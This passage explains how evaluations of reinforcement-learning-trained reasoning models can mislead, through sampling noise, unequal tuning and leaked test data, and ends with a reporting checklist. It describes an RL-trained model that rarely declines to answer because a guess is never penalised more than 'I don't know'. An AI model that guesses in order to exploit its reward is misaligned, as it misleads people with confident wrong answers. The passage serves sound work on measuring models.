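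Small changes in set-up can affect scores as much as a new reward. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computing clusters moved its AIME score by up to 8 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a rate that had been 24% came out at 1.1% because a default setting in the software had silently turned off the model's reasoning. The team noticed only because it had re-run the baseline that day.

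Repeating an evaluation with different random seeds reduces the noise from sampling answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten repeats for tests as small as AIME. When they did this for Open-RS3, a small model trained with reinforcement learning, it scored 29.7% on the 2024 AIME, about the same as its starting model's 28.7%. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the developers' reported score as 46.7% and the score from its own re-test as 30.9%.

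Repeating an evaluation on the same 30 questions can't show whether a gain carries over to other questions. LIMR, another trained model, scored 10 points above its starting model on the 2024 AIME and about a point below it on the 2025 AIME. Repeating the evaluation also doesn't measure the differences between training runs, which were very large in the random-reward experiments.

Unequal tuning can also make one design look better than another when it isn't. Suppose the scores of equally good settings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 16 settings will then typically score about 5 points above average. A developer who tries 16 settings of a new mixture and one of the old should expect the new one to lead by about that much even if it is no better. Both designs need the same number of tuning attempts, and the final comparison needs questions that weren't used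 to choose the settings.

Accuracy can also hide a change in how often a model declines to answer. In a test of factual questions by Tu and colleagues, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was nearly equal (17.4% and 17.1%). A version with only supervised reasoning training left 76 unanswered, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause. But when a wrong answer and "I don't know" both receive a reward of 0, a guess never earns less than declining to answer.

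### What to report

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard that includes equal sampling budgets, at least three seeds, the share of unanswered questions and a check for leaked test data. For a composite reward, a useful report should state:

- the formula for every term, with its range, its weight, any gates, and the score for an empty or unreadable output
- how training normalises the rewards, and each term's effective weight at the start and end
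- the starting model, the training data, the group size, and the token limits in training and testing
- how many settings the developers tried for each design, and how they chose the final one
- results for the control runs, with the untrained model's best prompt and token limit
- accuracy, length and every other targeted measure at several weights, not just the best one
- the number of training runs, test questions and answers per question, with averages and spreads
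- results on a test newer than the model's training data, scored by a checker that training did not use
- the shares of answers that were cut off, unreadable or missing, along with the outputs themselves
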